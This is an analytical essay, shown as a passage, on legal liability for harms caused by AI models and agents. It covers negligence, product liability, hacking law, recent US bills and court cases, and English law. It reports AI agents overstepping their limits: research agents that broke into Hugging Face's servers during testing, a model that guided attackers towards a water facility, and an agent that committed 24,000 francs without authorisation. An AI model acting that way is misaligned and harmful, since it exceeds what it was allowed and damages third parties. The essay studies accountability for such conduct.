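He offers several grounds for the duty. Many developers have promised governments, including the US government, that they will guard against such behaviour. Courts have also created new duties before, for instance to protect privacy, when existing law fell behind ordinary ideas of right and wrong. The argument from promises is weaker than the comparison with privacy because, as he concedes, a victim could rarely show that they relied on a promise. The comparison with privacy still depends on judges being willing to create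 a new duty again.

The duty could matter a great deal to Hugging Face, because a court might treat much of what the company spent recovering from the breach as purely financial loss. The new duty would cover that spending, since breaking into another company's servers is plainly a crime when a person does it.

Ramakrishnan's other proposed change would make carelessness easier to prove. Courts already let juries infer carelessness from some accidents, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, without evidence of which worker dropped it. His malfunction rule would extend this to AI. If a victim showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, the case could go to a jury without expert testimony or any other evidence that the developer was careless. The victim would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

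A court could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that the developer specifically meant to prevent. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove it had taken reasonable care.

The Hugging Face breach would meet any of these definitions, although OpenAI might dispute this. OpenAI wanted its models to attack test targets, so it intended some criminal-looking behaviour, but it did not want them to attack another company.

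Even without the rule, a victim of a bad malfunction could probably find evidence of carelessness. The rule would make the case cheaper to bring and let the victim settle for more. It might also give victims less reason to investigate how a company made its decisions, and those investigations can inform the public. Ramakrishnan expects victims to investigate anyway, because juries award more when they see worse conduct. He cites the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, while OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

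### What reasonable care against cyber misuse would include

Both changes concern models that don't work as their developers intended. A criminal can also use a model that does, and Ramakrishnan leaves open how far the developer's duty of care should extend in that case. He rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that the developer should have no duty. He also thinks judges may need to limit the duty so that fear of lawsuits doesn't lead developers to suppress useful abilities. A court in the town's case would therefore have to decide what a careful developer does.

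Reasonable care would start with testing, because a developer cannot guard against abilities it has not measured. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, told a Senate hearing about an AI model that had guided attackers towards the control network of a water facility. After that testimony, a developer would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack on the town. But testing also creates a record that a claimant can use in court, which gives a company some reason to test less.

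A developer can also control who gets the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic released one powerful model first to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that people who want its models for high-risk security work may verify their identity. Such practices would help a claimant suing another developer, because they show that these precautions are feasible. Reasonable care can include a precaution that most of an industry neglects. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had none.

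A developer that hosts its model can monitor accounts, as Anthropic did when it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group. Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the alerts, and a company that ignored a clear warning would have a weak defense before a jury.

A developer must also protect its model's weights, since it cannot monitor a stolen copy. Claimants may be helped by *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that those who keep anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A court could reason similarly about a model that can disable a water system, but only if it accepted that the weights are comparably dangerous.

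Learned Hand's formula gives a rough way to decide how much care the law requires. Suppose that checking the identity of everyone who wants advanced hacking abilities would cost a developer $20 million a year and would prevent one $50 million attack every two years. The expected saving is $25 million a year, so reasonable care requires the checks. If half the attackers it turned away would use another company's model instead, the saving falls to $12.5 million, which is less than the checks cost. The developer's best defence may therefore be that its competitors don't make similar checks.

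California and New York now require large developers to publish their precautions against certain catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. A claimant who suffered losses because a developer didn't take a precaution it had published would have simple evidence of carelessness. Taking every published precaution would help the developer's defense, but a jury could still find those precautions inadequate.

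### A developer that cannot pay for the harm

Negligence has another advantage over strict liability when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. Weil proposes punitive damages to address this problem.

Suppose a developer has $200 million, and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A precaution costing $1.5 million would halve that chance and prevent $5 million in expected harm, so the developer ought to take it.

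| | Strict liability | Negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected liability without the precaution | $2 million (1% of $200 million) | $2 million |
| Expected liability with the precaution | $1 million (0.5% of $200 million) | Nothing, because the developer took reasonable care |
| Saving in expected liability | $1 million | $2 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Developer's decision | Skips it | Takes it |

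Victims as a group do better under negligence, even though they get nothing if the disaster happens anyway. Their expected loss is $5 million, compared with $8 million under strict liability, where they face $10 million of expected harm and recover $2 million.

The result depends on how accurately courts judge care. If a developer expects to lose more than half its cases even after taking the precaution, the precaution saves it less than $1.5 million, and it will not take it. It will also skip the precaution if it expects to escape liability more than a quarter of the time without it. The malfunction rule would help with the second problem, because it makes it harder for careless developers to escape liability while still letting careful ones defend their conduct.

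Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that better testing may protect it from ruin. Under strict liability, the lawyers can't make that argument, so more of the decision about testing falls to people who may care less about the risk.

All this applies to small developers and to catastrophes. A developer with $200 million could pay for all the harm to the town, so strict liability would give it a reason to take any precaution that cost less than the damages it expected to avoid.

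### Defective designs and missing warnings

States differ on which of two tests they use to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the risk-utility test, a jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible and how much it would have cost. Most states expect the victim to identify the safer design. In California, if the victim shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps victims a great deal when only the developer knows how it built the model.

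Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits a toaster that catches fire better than it suits the attack on the town, where the consumer was the attacker and the model did what they expected. Ramakrishnan thinks the law on AI should take into account the expectations of society as a whole, not just those of consumers.

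A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that it knew or should have known about. Warning the attacker would have achieved nothing, but it might have helped to warn the deployer, the business that built the coding agent. If the developer knew that its model could break into industrial systems and kept this from the deployer, the deployer had less reason to check its customers.

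These tests fit some failures badly. Developers do not choose most of a model's behaviour directly, because training finds the weights through automated trial and error. Ramakrishnan argues that asking about alternative designs may confuse the jury if the complaint is that a company tested too little. Other failures do not involve design. If the developer's staff ignored an alert about the attacker, a negligence claim could succeed even though the model had no defect.

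A victim must also persuade the court that the model is a product. The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought against a chatbot company after her teenage son died by suicide. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, treating the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. The company settled this case and four related ones in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

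A developer sued over the attack on the town would argue that its model's help to the attacker was expression. The residents could answer that an agent operating a computer is acting, not expressing an idea. Courts have disagreed on whether ordinary software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one, while a California trial judge decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not, but allowed negligence claims against them to proceed.

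Even if models are products, the law covers only those that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially. The limits matter most in these situations:

- **Hosted models.** Customers never get a copy of the model, so a developer can argue that it provides a service.
- **Internal models.** OpenAI had not released the research model responsible for much of the Hugging Face breach, so a product claim over that model would probably fail.
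- **Free models.** A company that publishes weights to promote its paid products may count as a commercial distributor, but one with no commercial motive almost certainly does not.

Theft causes a similar problem, because a developer whose weights are stolen has not distributed them. Negligence covers all these situations, so Ramakrishnan thinks product liability can add to it but not replace it.

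### Bills that would settle some of these questions

Two current proposals would treat AI as a product by statute, and another would extend hacking law to the companies behind AI agents.

| | AI LEAD Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of law | Federal bill | Template for state laws | Federal bill |
| What it covers | Nearly all AI systems | General-purpose models capable of serious harm without meaningful human control | AI agents that hack |
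| When developers are liable | Defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous product | A defect under state product law, judged partly by listed safety practices | Failure to use reasonable safeguards when they knew or should have known the agent could hack |
| When deployers or operators are liable | After substantially modifying or intentionally misusing the system, or when the developer cannot be made to pay | When their conduct helped cause the harm | When they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage |

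The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. If a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would have to pay instead and could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would give deployers a reason to avoid developers that could not pay. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering their systems there. The act would also cover harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards.

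The state template is the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. Unlike the institute's strict liability bill, it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount, so the attack on the town would qualify. It would treat hosted models as products and bar developers from arguing that a model acted on its own. Courts would have to consider a model's testing, access controls, monitoring and protection against theft when deciding whether it was defective. These factors amount to a test of reasonable care, and they would bring into a product case some of the conduct that the usual design tests leave out.

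The template would also require developers to keep safety records for six years. If a developer could not produce them, a court could assume that the missing records were unfavourable. This would make carelessness easier to prove without assuming, as the malfunction rule does, that a model's bad behaviour suggests it. Like the institute's strict liability bill, the template would void contracts that make deployers repay developers.

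The template has gaps, however. It does not define harm, so states could keep their usual limits on recovering lost income. It makes every responsible company in the AI supply chain jointly and severally liable, but only "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A developer could argue that this wording limits its liability to its own share. The template also leaves unclear whether someone harmed by a developer's internal model would still have to show that the developer had distributed it.

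According to 葉, Hawley and Murphy's bill would instead amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that existing law handles AI agents poorly, especially when no person intended the crime.

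The bill would address this by making developers responsible for missing safeguards. It would have to override a sentence in the current act that bars civil suits over negligently designed software. The criminal penalties are harder to justify because a jury could convict a developer that did not know its agent could hack but should have known, and criminal law usually requires more than negligence. Murphy said executives could go to prison. That threat might make companies more careful, but it could also lead them to remove abilities that defenders need.

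Hawley, a sponsor of both federal bills, told the Senate hearing that AI developers should face product liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He may not win his party's support. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that his call for new AI regulation put him at odds with many Republicans and the White House.

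### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

On 29 September 2026, the day before that hearing, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit rests on California's computer crime law, not on negligence or product liability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused its agents to do so, and took or used data from them. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

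LASST also relies on a California law, in effect since 1 January 2026, that bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This removes OpenAI's most obvious defence, but LASST still has to prove that the company acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. OpenAI's account of the early warnings partly supports this, but the company also reported that it noticed the suspicious activity only after the intrusion had ended. It may therefore have known that agents were misbehaving inside a test environment without knowing that they were breaking into another company.

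LASST may also have to show that it is entitled to sue. California's computer crime law lets the owners and lessees of the affected computers and data bring civil claims, and Hugging Face, not LASST, ran the servers that OpenAI's agents entered. A court could dismiss the case on that ground without deciding whether OpenAI was responsible for its agents.

OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". In early October the case was still at its opening stage, and the court had not ruled on the claims. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

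If Hugging Face itself sued for negligence, it would need to prove that a careful company would have prevented the intrusion, but not that OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's decision to resume testing after the early warnings would be strong evidence of carelessness. Hugging Face's main difficulty would be recovering costs that did not come from physical damage.

### The town's claims against the developer

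The town's negligence claim would depend on what the developer's records showed. The claim would probably fail if the developer had tested the model's hacking ability, checked the business that built the coding agent and seen no sign of trouble before the attack. If the developer's monitoring had flagged the attacker's activity two weeks earlier and nobody had followed up, the residents would have a good case, provided they could show that a response would have prevented the attack. The developer could not easily blame the attacker, because the monitoring was meant to stop attackers.

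The malfunction rule might help the residents, depending on what the attacker told the agent. If the attacker posed convincingly as a security tester working for the utility, a human contractor might have been fooled too, and the agent's behaviour would not look much like a crime. If the agent continued after the attacker had made it clear that the goal was to cut off the town's water, a person doing the same would be an accomplice. The residents could then argue that the agent's behaviour was enough to take their case to a jury.

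A product liability claim would avoid some arguments about the developer's conduct, but the residents would have to show that the hosted model was a product and, in most states, that a safer design existed. The developer would answer that a model trained to refuse the attacker would also refuse the security firm that the utility hires to find flaws in its systems. The residents' best example of a safer design might be a version that helps only verified customers find such flaws.

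If the residents and the utility won, the amount the developer owed would depend heavily on state law. Suppose a jury put 50 per cent of the blame on the attacker, 20 per cent on the software seller, 15 per cent on the utility and 15 per cent on the developer. If each defendant paid only its own share, the developer would owe $2.25 million of the $15 million in injuries and physical damage. Under joint and several liability, it might have to pay $13.5 million, made up of the residents' full $5 million and $8.5 million of the utility's $10 million loss. The utility would bear the other $1.5 million because it was 15 per cent at fault.

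The businesses would probably recover none of their $35 million in losses, whether they sued for negligence or a defective product. Ramakrishnan's wider duty might not help them either, because the agent broke into the utility's system, not theirs. Hawley and Murphy's bill could give them a better argument. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets people sue over certain losses from hacking, including revenue lost to an interruption of service. The businesses would argue that losing their water counts as an interruption of service, and the developer would reply that the act protects computer services, not water supplies.

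## Liability for attackers, users and deployers

Under some of these rules, a model developer could owe millions of dollars for an attack that it did not plan or want. Many people think the attacker should pay for the harm to the town instead. If anyone else has to pay, they think it should be the deployer, which sold the attacker a coding agent and decided what that agent could do.

### The case for blaming those who choose the harm

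An attacker who cuts off a town's water knows that it is a crime, while the developer made a product that millions of people use for honest work and could not have listed every use in advance.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, made a widely read version of this argument in his newsletter *The Batch* in 2024, when he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Ng compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, he argues, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful. He wants lawmakers to regulate particular applications rather than the underlying technology.

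The deployer in the town's case knows things that the developer does not. It chose to sell a coding agent, gave the agent its tools and took the attacker's payment. It could have restricted the agent to systems that the customer had shown they owned. Precautions like this can be cheap and precise. In the Australian gym case, the assistant's maker could have stopped it from removing another customer from the waiting list by requiring the user's approval for every change, without making the underlying model worse at anything.

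Ng's comparison works less well for hosted models. A motor maker cannot see who switches on the motor, but a developer that hosts its model receives every request and can refuse it. His distinction also gives less protection to a company that makes both the technology and the application. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding agents, so if the town's attacker had bought one of those, the developer would be responsible under Ng's rule.

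### Suppliers whose customers commit crimes

American courts have long had to decide when a business shares the blame for a customer's crime. In three recent cases, the Supreme Court ruled for the business without a dissent.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that Twitter, Facebook and Google had not knowingly given substantial help to a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim had sued under a federal anti-terrorism law, arguing that the companies aided the group by letting it post and recruit. The Court found that the companies had treated Islamic State like any other user, and that the relatives were mainly complaining that the companies had not done enough to remove the group. It left room for a different result if a business provides its service in an unusual way or sells something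 so dangerous that supplying a terrorist group amounts to helping it.

In **Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025)**, Mexico sued American gun makers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. A 2005 federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, generally bars lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns. It allows a claim if the maker "knowingly violated" a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico argued that this exception applied because the makers had aided the dealers' illegal sales. The Supreme Court found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, and it did not reach the makers' arguments about proximate cause, according to Transnational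 Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

**Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment (2026).** Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a monitoring firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about subscribers' accounts used for illegal copying. Sony pointed out that Cox closed only 32 accounts for copying while closing hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A claimant can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service had no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it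 is not enough.

*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) concludes that the majority in *Cox v. Sony* seemingly rejected an older test that made a provider liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but wanted to keep that test, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers.

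The AI image company Midjourney has already cited the decision in trying to narrow a copyright suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading the decision, which still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

### How far these cases protect a model developer

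All three cases concerned whether a business shared responsibility for somebody else's wrongdoing. They make it very hard to argue that a developer aided the attack on the town unless someone at the company knew about it and chose to help. The residents' negligence claim would survive, because it would come under state law and concern whether the developer was careless in its own testing and monitoring, which the cases do not decide. The developer would still cite the cases to argue more broadly that ordinary businesses have no general duty to police their customers.

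The facts also differ, especially in how much each business could see and control.

| Supplier | What it could see | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social media companies | Public posts and accounts | Remove posts and accounts |
| Gun makers | Which dealers they supplied, but not each sale to a customer | Cut off dealers or set conditions for them |
| Cox | Which accounts drew complaints, but not which person was responsible | Warn, suspend or disconnect a whole account |
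| Developer hosting a model | Each request and the model's response | Refuse a single request or close an account |

The Court stressed that internet providers have limited knowledge of how people use their services and cannot directly control that use. Neither point holds for the developer of a hosted model. The model also writes code for the attacker, while an internet provider only carries the attacker's messages. But a developer that stores millions of conversations does not know what is in all of them, and a judge would be unlikely to treat an unread log as knowledge.

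A developer's legal position changes once its staff have read and understood an alert. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than any honest practice could use. A developer that kept serving an attacker after its staff had confirmed the attack would resemble that company. A judge in a hacking case need not follow *Cox*, even though Cox also kept serving accounts it knew were infringing, because the Court based that ruling on copyright precedents.

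The gun law goes further than any of these rulings. Congress passed it after a wave of lawsuits over criminals' use of guns (Wiley, *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico’s Gun Lawsuit*, 2025). No similar federal statute covers AI models. The gun law still lets victims sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to use it dangerously. If Congress copied the whole law for AI, a deployer that ignored obvious signs that a customer was dangerous could still face a claim.

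### What English judges would probably decide

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of senior English lawyers chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, reached a similar position in a different way. It published its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, on 7 July 2026. Judges do not have to follow the statement, but they are likely to consider it.

The Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will commit crimes but is not generally liable for them, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation (Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026)). It says a developer or deployer could still be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme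 the circumstances would have to be (Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

The second exception could matter a great deal for hosted models, since their developers usually have some power to prevent misuse. Asking whether they should have used it in a particular case is close to asking whether they took reasonable care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* also doubts the knife comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm. It cites *Begum v. Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to proceed against a shipbroker that had sold a ship for scrap knowing it would probably go to dangerous yards in Bangladesh. Even so, the firm expects successful claims against general-purpose developers to be very rare.

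The Taskforce treats harm from an AI's autonomous acts differently. It thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. On this view, OpenAI would have a much weaker defence over the Hugging Face breach than the developer would have over the attack on the town.

Deployers are more exposed to liability than developers in the Taskforce's analysis. The maker of a tool for reading medical scans can foresee the harm from a missed tumour more easily than the developer of the general model it is built on. A deployer that releases updates to deal with risks may also be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman notes that this could discourage updates, but thinks the risk of being sued for not providing them will probably outweigh that concern.

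Public services can face a stricter rule. A hospital cannot delegate its duty to protect its patients, so it could be liable for harm from a faulty AI diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step. It would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

### Proposals to shield developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) reports that it would protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use the developers' AI tools at work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its main design specifications and a model card, which describes what the model can and cannot do. The professional would remain responsible for checking the results. The bill is a narrow version of Ng's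 position, and it would not protect the developer in the town's case because the attacker was not a licensed professional.

SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026, proposed a much broader liability shield. It would have protected developers of the most expensive models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have lost this protection if they caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, or had not published safety reports. A careless developer could therefore have been liable for an attack on one town but not for a campaign that did $1 billion of damage, which is hard to justify as deterrence. The Future of Life Institute instead wants strict liability at similar thresholds.

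A conditional shield also gives companies little reason to meet its conditions if they are unlikely to be liable anyway. In 1998 Congress offered internet providers protection from some copyright claims if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sony argued that this offer would be pointless if providers were not liable for serving known infringers. The Court answered that the 1998 law created defences, not liability. After *Cox*, providers need that protection much less, and a similar offer to AI developers would have the same weakness if it covered crimes by their customers.

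The Trump administration opposes liability shields for AI laboratories. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that frontier laboratories were asking for liability shields or antitrust waivers instead of taking responsibility for what they build (Uren 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*). Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that six days later Bessent mocked the idea that laboratories could warn of a 10 per cent chance of extinction while asking the government to take on their liability, and said they "can slow down any time they want to." The former White House adviser David Sacks also holds that developers are responsible for the safety of their technology.

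Refusing to create a liability shield leaves developers with their existing liability, which may be small when a customer commits the crime. Bessent's example, the Hugging Face breach, involved no customer, and he called it the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility.

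The White House's Super Intelligence Force warned companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately. It has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to the software vendor Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such a policy could spare a company a government penalty, but agencies could not use it to cancel a victim's claim for damages.

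### Attackers out of reach and agents without intent

Holding whoever chose the harm responsible works best when a court can reach that person. The music companies sued Cox partly because suing individual downloaders did little to reduce copying, even though the companies could often identify them. Victims of a cyberattack usually have a harder time suing the attacker, who may have used a false name and a stolen payment card and may live in a country that will not enforce an American judgment.

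In other cases, the victim can find the people involved, but none of them intended the harm. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's most serious offence for damaging a computer requires intent to cause the damage. Its other damage offences cover reckless or even accidental damage, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without permission. The town's attacker clearly meant to get in, and using an agent to do it is no defence. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack test targets, not Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to identify anyone who intended that break-in. Civil claims under the act face the same problem.

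Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case over such a breach would succeed. He thinks the company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway (Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026)). That is stricter than the usual meaning of recklessness, which is consciously ignoring a serious risk. Calo also expects that proving a company could have anticipated such a breach will be easier now that breaches have started to happen.

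Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anybody being liable (The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026)). *AI liability enters the real world*, by the English law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, concludes that autonomy does not create a "liability vacuum" in English law. Weil's warning is right about hacking law and about companies that took reasonable care, but it is too strong for a careless company whose agent injures people or damages equipment, because negligence does not require intent.

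When an agent exceeds its instructions, a court must also separate the user's responsibility from the developer's. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes using the agent's log to find where it departed from the job the user authorised. In one example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to seek access but not to spend that money. The user's defence would resemble the one employers have when a worker abandons the job to do something else, and Yao would then look to product liability for the developer's share.

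This method works better for runaway agents than for crimes. The log of the attack on the town would show that the agent did what its user wanted, so the blame would fall on that user, whom nobody can find.

### Contracts that leave small deployers with the bill

The deployer is easier to find, but its contract with the developer may leave it with most of the cost. The UK Taskforce expects companies in an AI supply chain to divide liability mainly through contracts. A&O Shearman describes businesses that build on other companies' models as the "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to their customers but unable to recover the money from the developer.

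Suppose the town's deployer paid the developer $300,000 in the past year, and their contract limits the developer's liability to that amount. If the deployer had to pay $3 million because the developer had concealed a known danger, the deployer could recover only a tenth of its loss from the developer, unless a court refused to enforce the limit.

The contract might also require the deployer to repay the developer for any claim arising from the conduct of the deployer's customers. The residents never signed the contract, so they could still sue the developer. But the developer could then recover its payment from the deployer, and if the deployer was nearly bankrupt, the developer would be competing with the residents for its remaining money. The AI LEAD Act would make the deployer pay victims if the developer was insolvent, but a small deployer may run out of money first.

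### The attack on the town

The attacker would probably owe the whole $50 million, since courts are much less willing to use the economic loss rule to protect people who cause harm on purpose, but the judgment would be worth nothing because nobody ever finds the attacker.

That leaves the deployer, whose terms of use banned hacking. But a ban that nobody enforces is weak evidence of reasonable care. The residents would ask whether the deployer checked who the customer was, why it let a coding agent connect to a stranger's pumps, and whether it noticed anything wrong. If a court found it careless and it had $4 million in assets and insurance, paying out all of it would cover only 8 per cent of the victims' losses.

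The deployer's limited wealth would also weaken its incentive to take care. Suppose that checking customers and restricting the agent would cost $50,000 a year and would remove a 1-in-200 annual chance of such an attack. The expected injuries and physical damage come to $75,000 a year, so reasonable care requires the precautions. But the deployer can lose only $4 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. It would skip the precautions to save money unless it had more than $10 million to lose.

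The outcome would be very different if the user were a legitimate security firm, hired to test another utility, whose agent strayed into the town's system. The residents would have an identifiable, probably insured defendant that had chosen to run an agent close to working pumps. They could sue it for negligence even though nobody intended the break-in. Under the Taskforce's approach, the deployer and developer would probably be liable too if they could have foreseen an agent straying in this way.

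In the original case, the developer could make up for the deployer's weak incentive by requiring every business that builds on its model to check its customers and restrict its agents, and by cutting off those that don't comply. But if the law puts all the liability on attackers, users and deployers, the developer has little financial reason to cut off a paying customer.

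## Liability for software sellers and infrastructure operators

The agent that attacked the town could not have cut off the water without the flaw in the utility's remote-access product. If the seller had removed that flaw, no attacker could have used it, whichever AI model they had.

### Flaws that sellers know how to prevent

Many of the flaws that attackers exploit are old and well understood. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness. Jim Dempsey (2025), in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, notes that 21 entries on the 2024 list were also on the 2023 list, and 15 were on every list from 2019 to 2023. Dempsey, a lecturer at Berkeley's law school, has long argued that sellers should pay for losses from such flaws.

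Many of the software flaws that attackers exploit are memory errors. Older programming languages, chiefly C and C++, let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control. Google estimated in 2024 that memory errors made up 75 per cent of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no patch yet. Newer languages such as Rust prevent these errors. Android 13, which Google released in 2022, contained 1.5 million lines of Rust with no known memory errors.

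Google alone has hundreds of millions of lines of the old code, and researchers there and at Apple have concluded that rewriting it on a large scale is impractical. Dempsey would therefore accept partial measures from sellers, such as isolating risky components so that a flaw in one cannot do wider damage. He is less lenient about the devices that control pumps and power lines, some of which still use a default password or none.

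Leaving such flaws in place is riskier when AI makes attacks easier. Suppose a company sells remote-access software to 400 water utilities and could remove its worst flaws for $2 million. While few people have the skill to attack such an obscure product, the chance of a successful attack in the next five years might be 1 in 50. A successful attack would do $50 million in harm, so the expected harm is $1 million, which is less than the repair would cost. If AI models raise the chance to 1 in 5, the expected harm rises to $10 million and the seller ought to make the repair. But a seller that pays for none of the harm has no more reason to act than before, unless it expects to lose customers.

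The industry says that customers punish insecure sellers and can negotiate security terms. But security experts told The Record for *The struggle for software liability* that few customers have the bargaining power or knowledge to demand anything, and the town's utility certainly could not have inspected the product's code. The article also reports two other objections. One is that makers of food or cars rarely have to answer for criminals who deliberately exploit their mistakes. The other is that phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords, does great damage without any flaw in the software. That is true, but a seller would rarely owe anything for an attack that used a stolen password, so phishing is a weak reason to excuse sellers when their own flaw let the attacker in.

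### Licences, contracts and the Delta lawsuit

Almost every software licence limits the seller's liability. A typical one disclaims any promise that the product is fit for its purpose, caps damages at about what the customer paid in a year, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. American courts usually enforce these terms in contracts between businesses. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told The Record that software is "just a golden-child industry", because the law has protected it from almost all liability since it began.

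The economic loss rule reinforces the licence's limits on liability. When two companies have a contract, courts often use the rule to stop one from recovering in tort what the contract does not allow.

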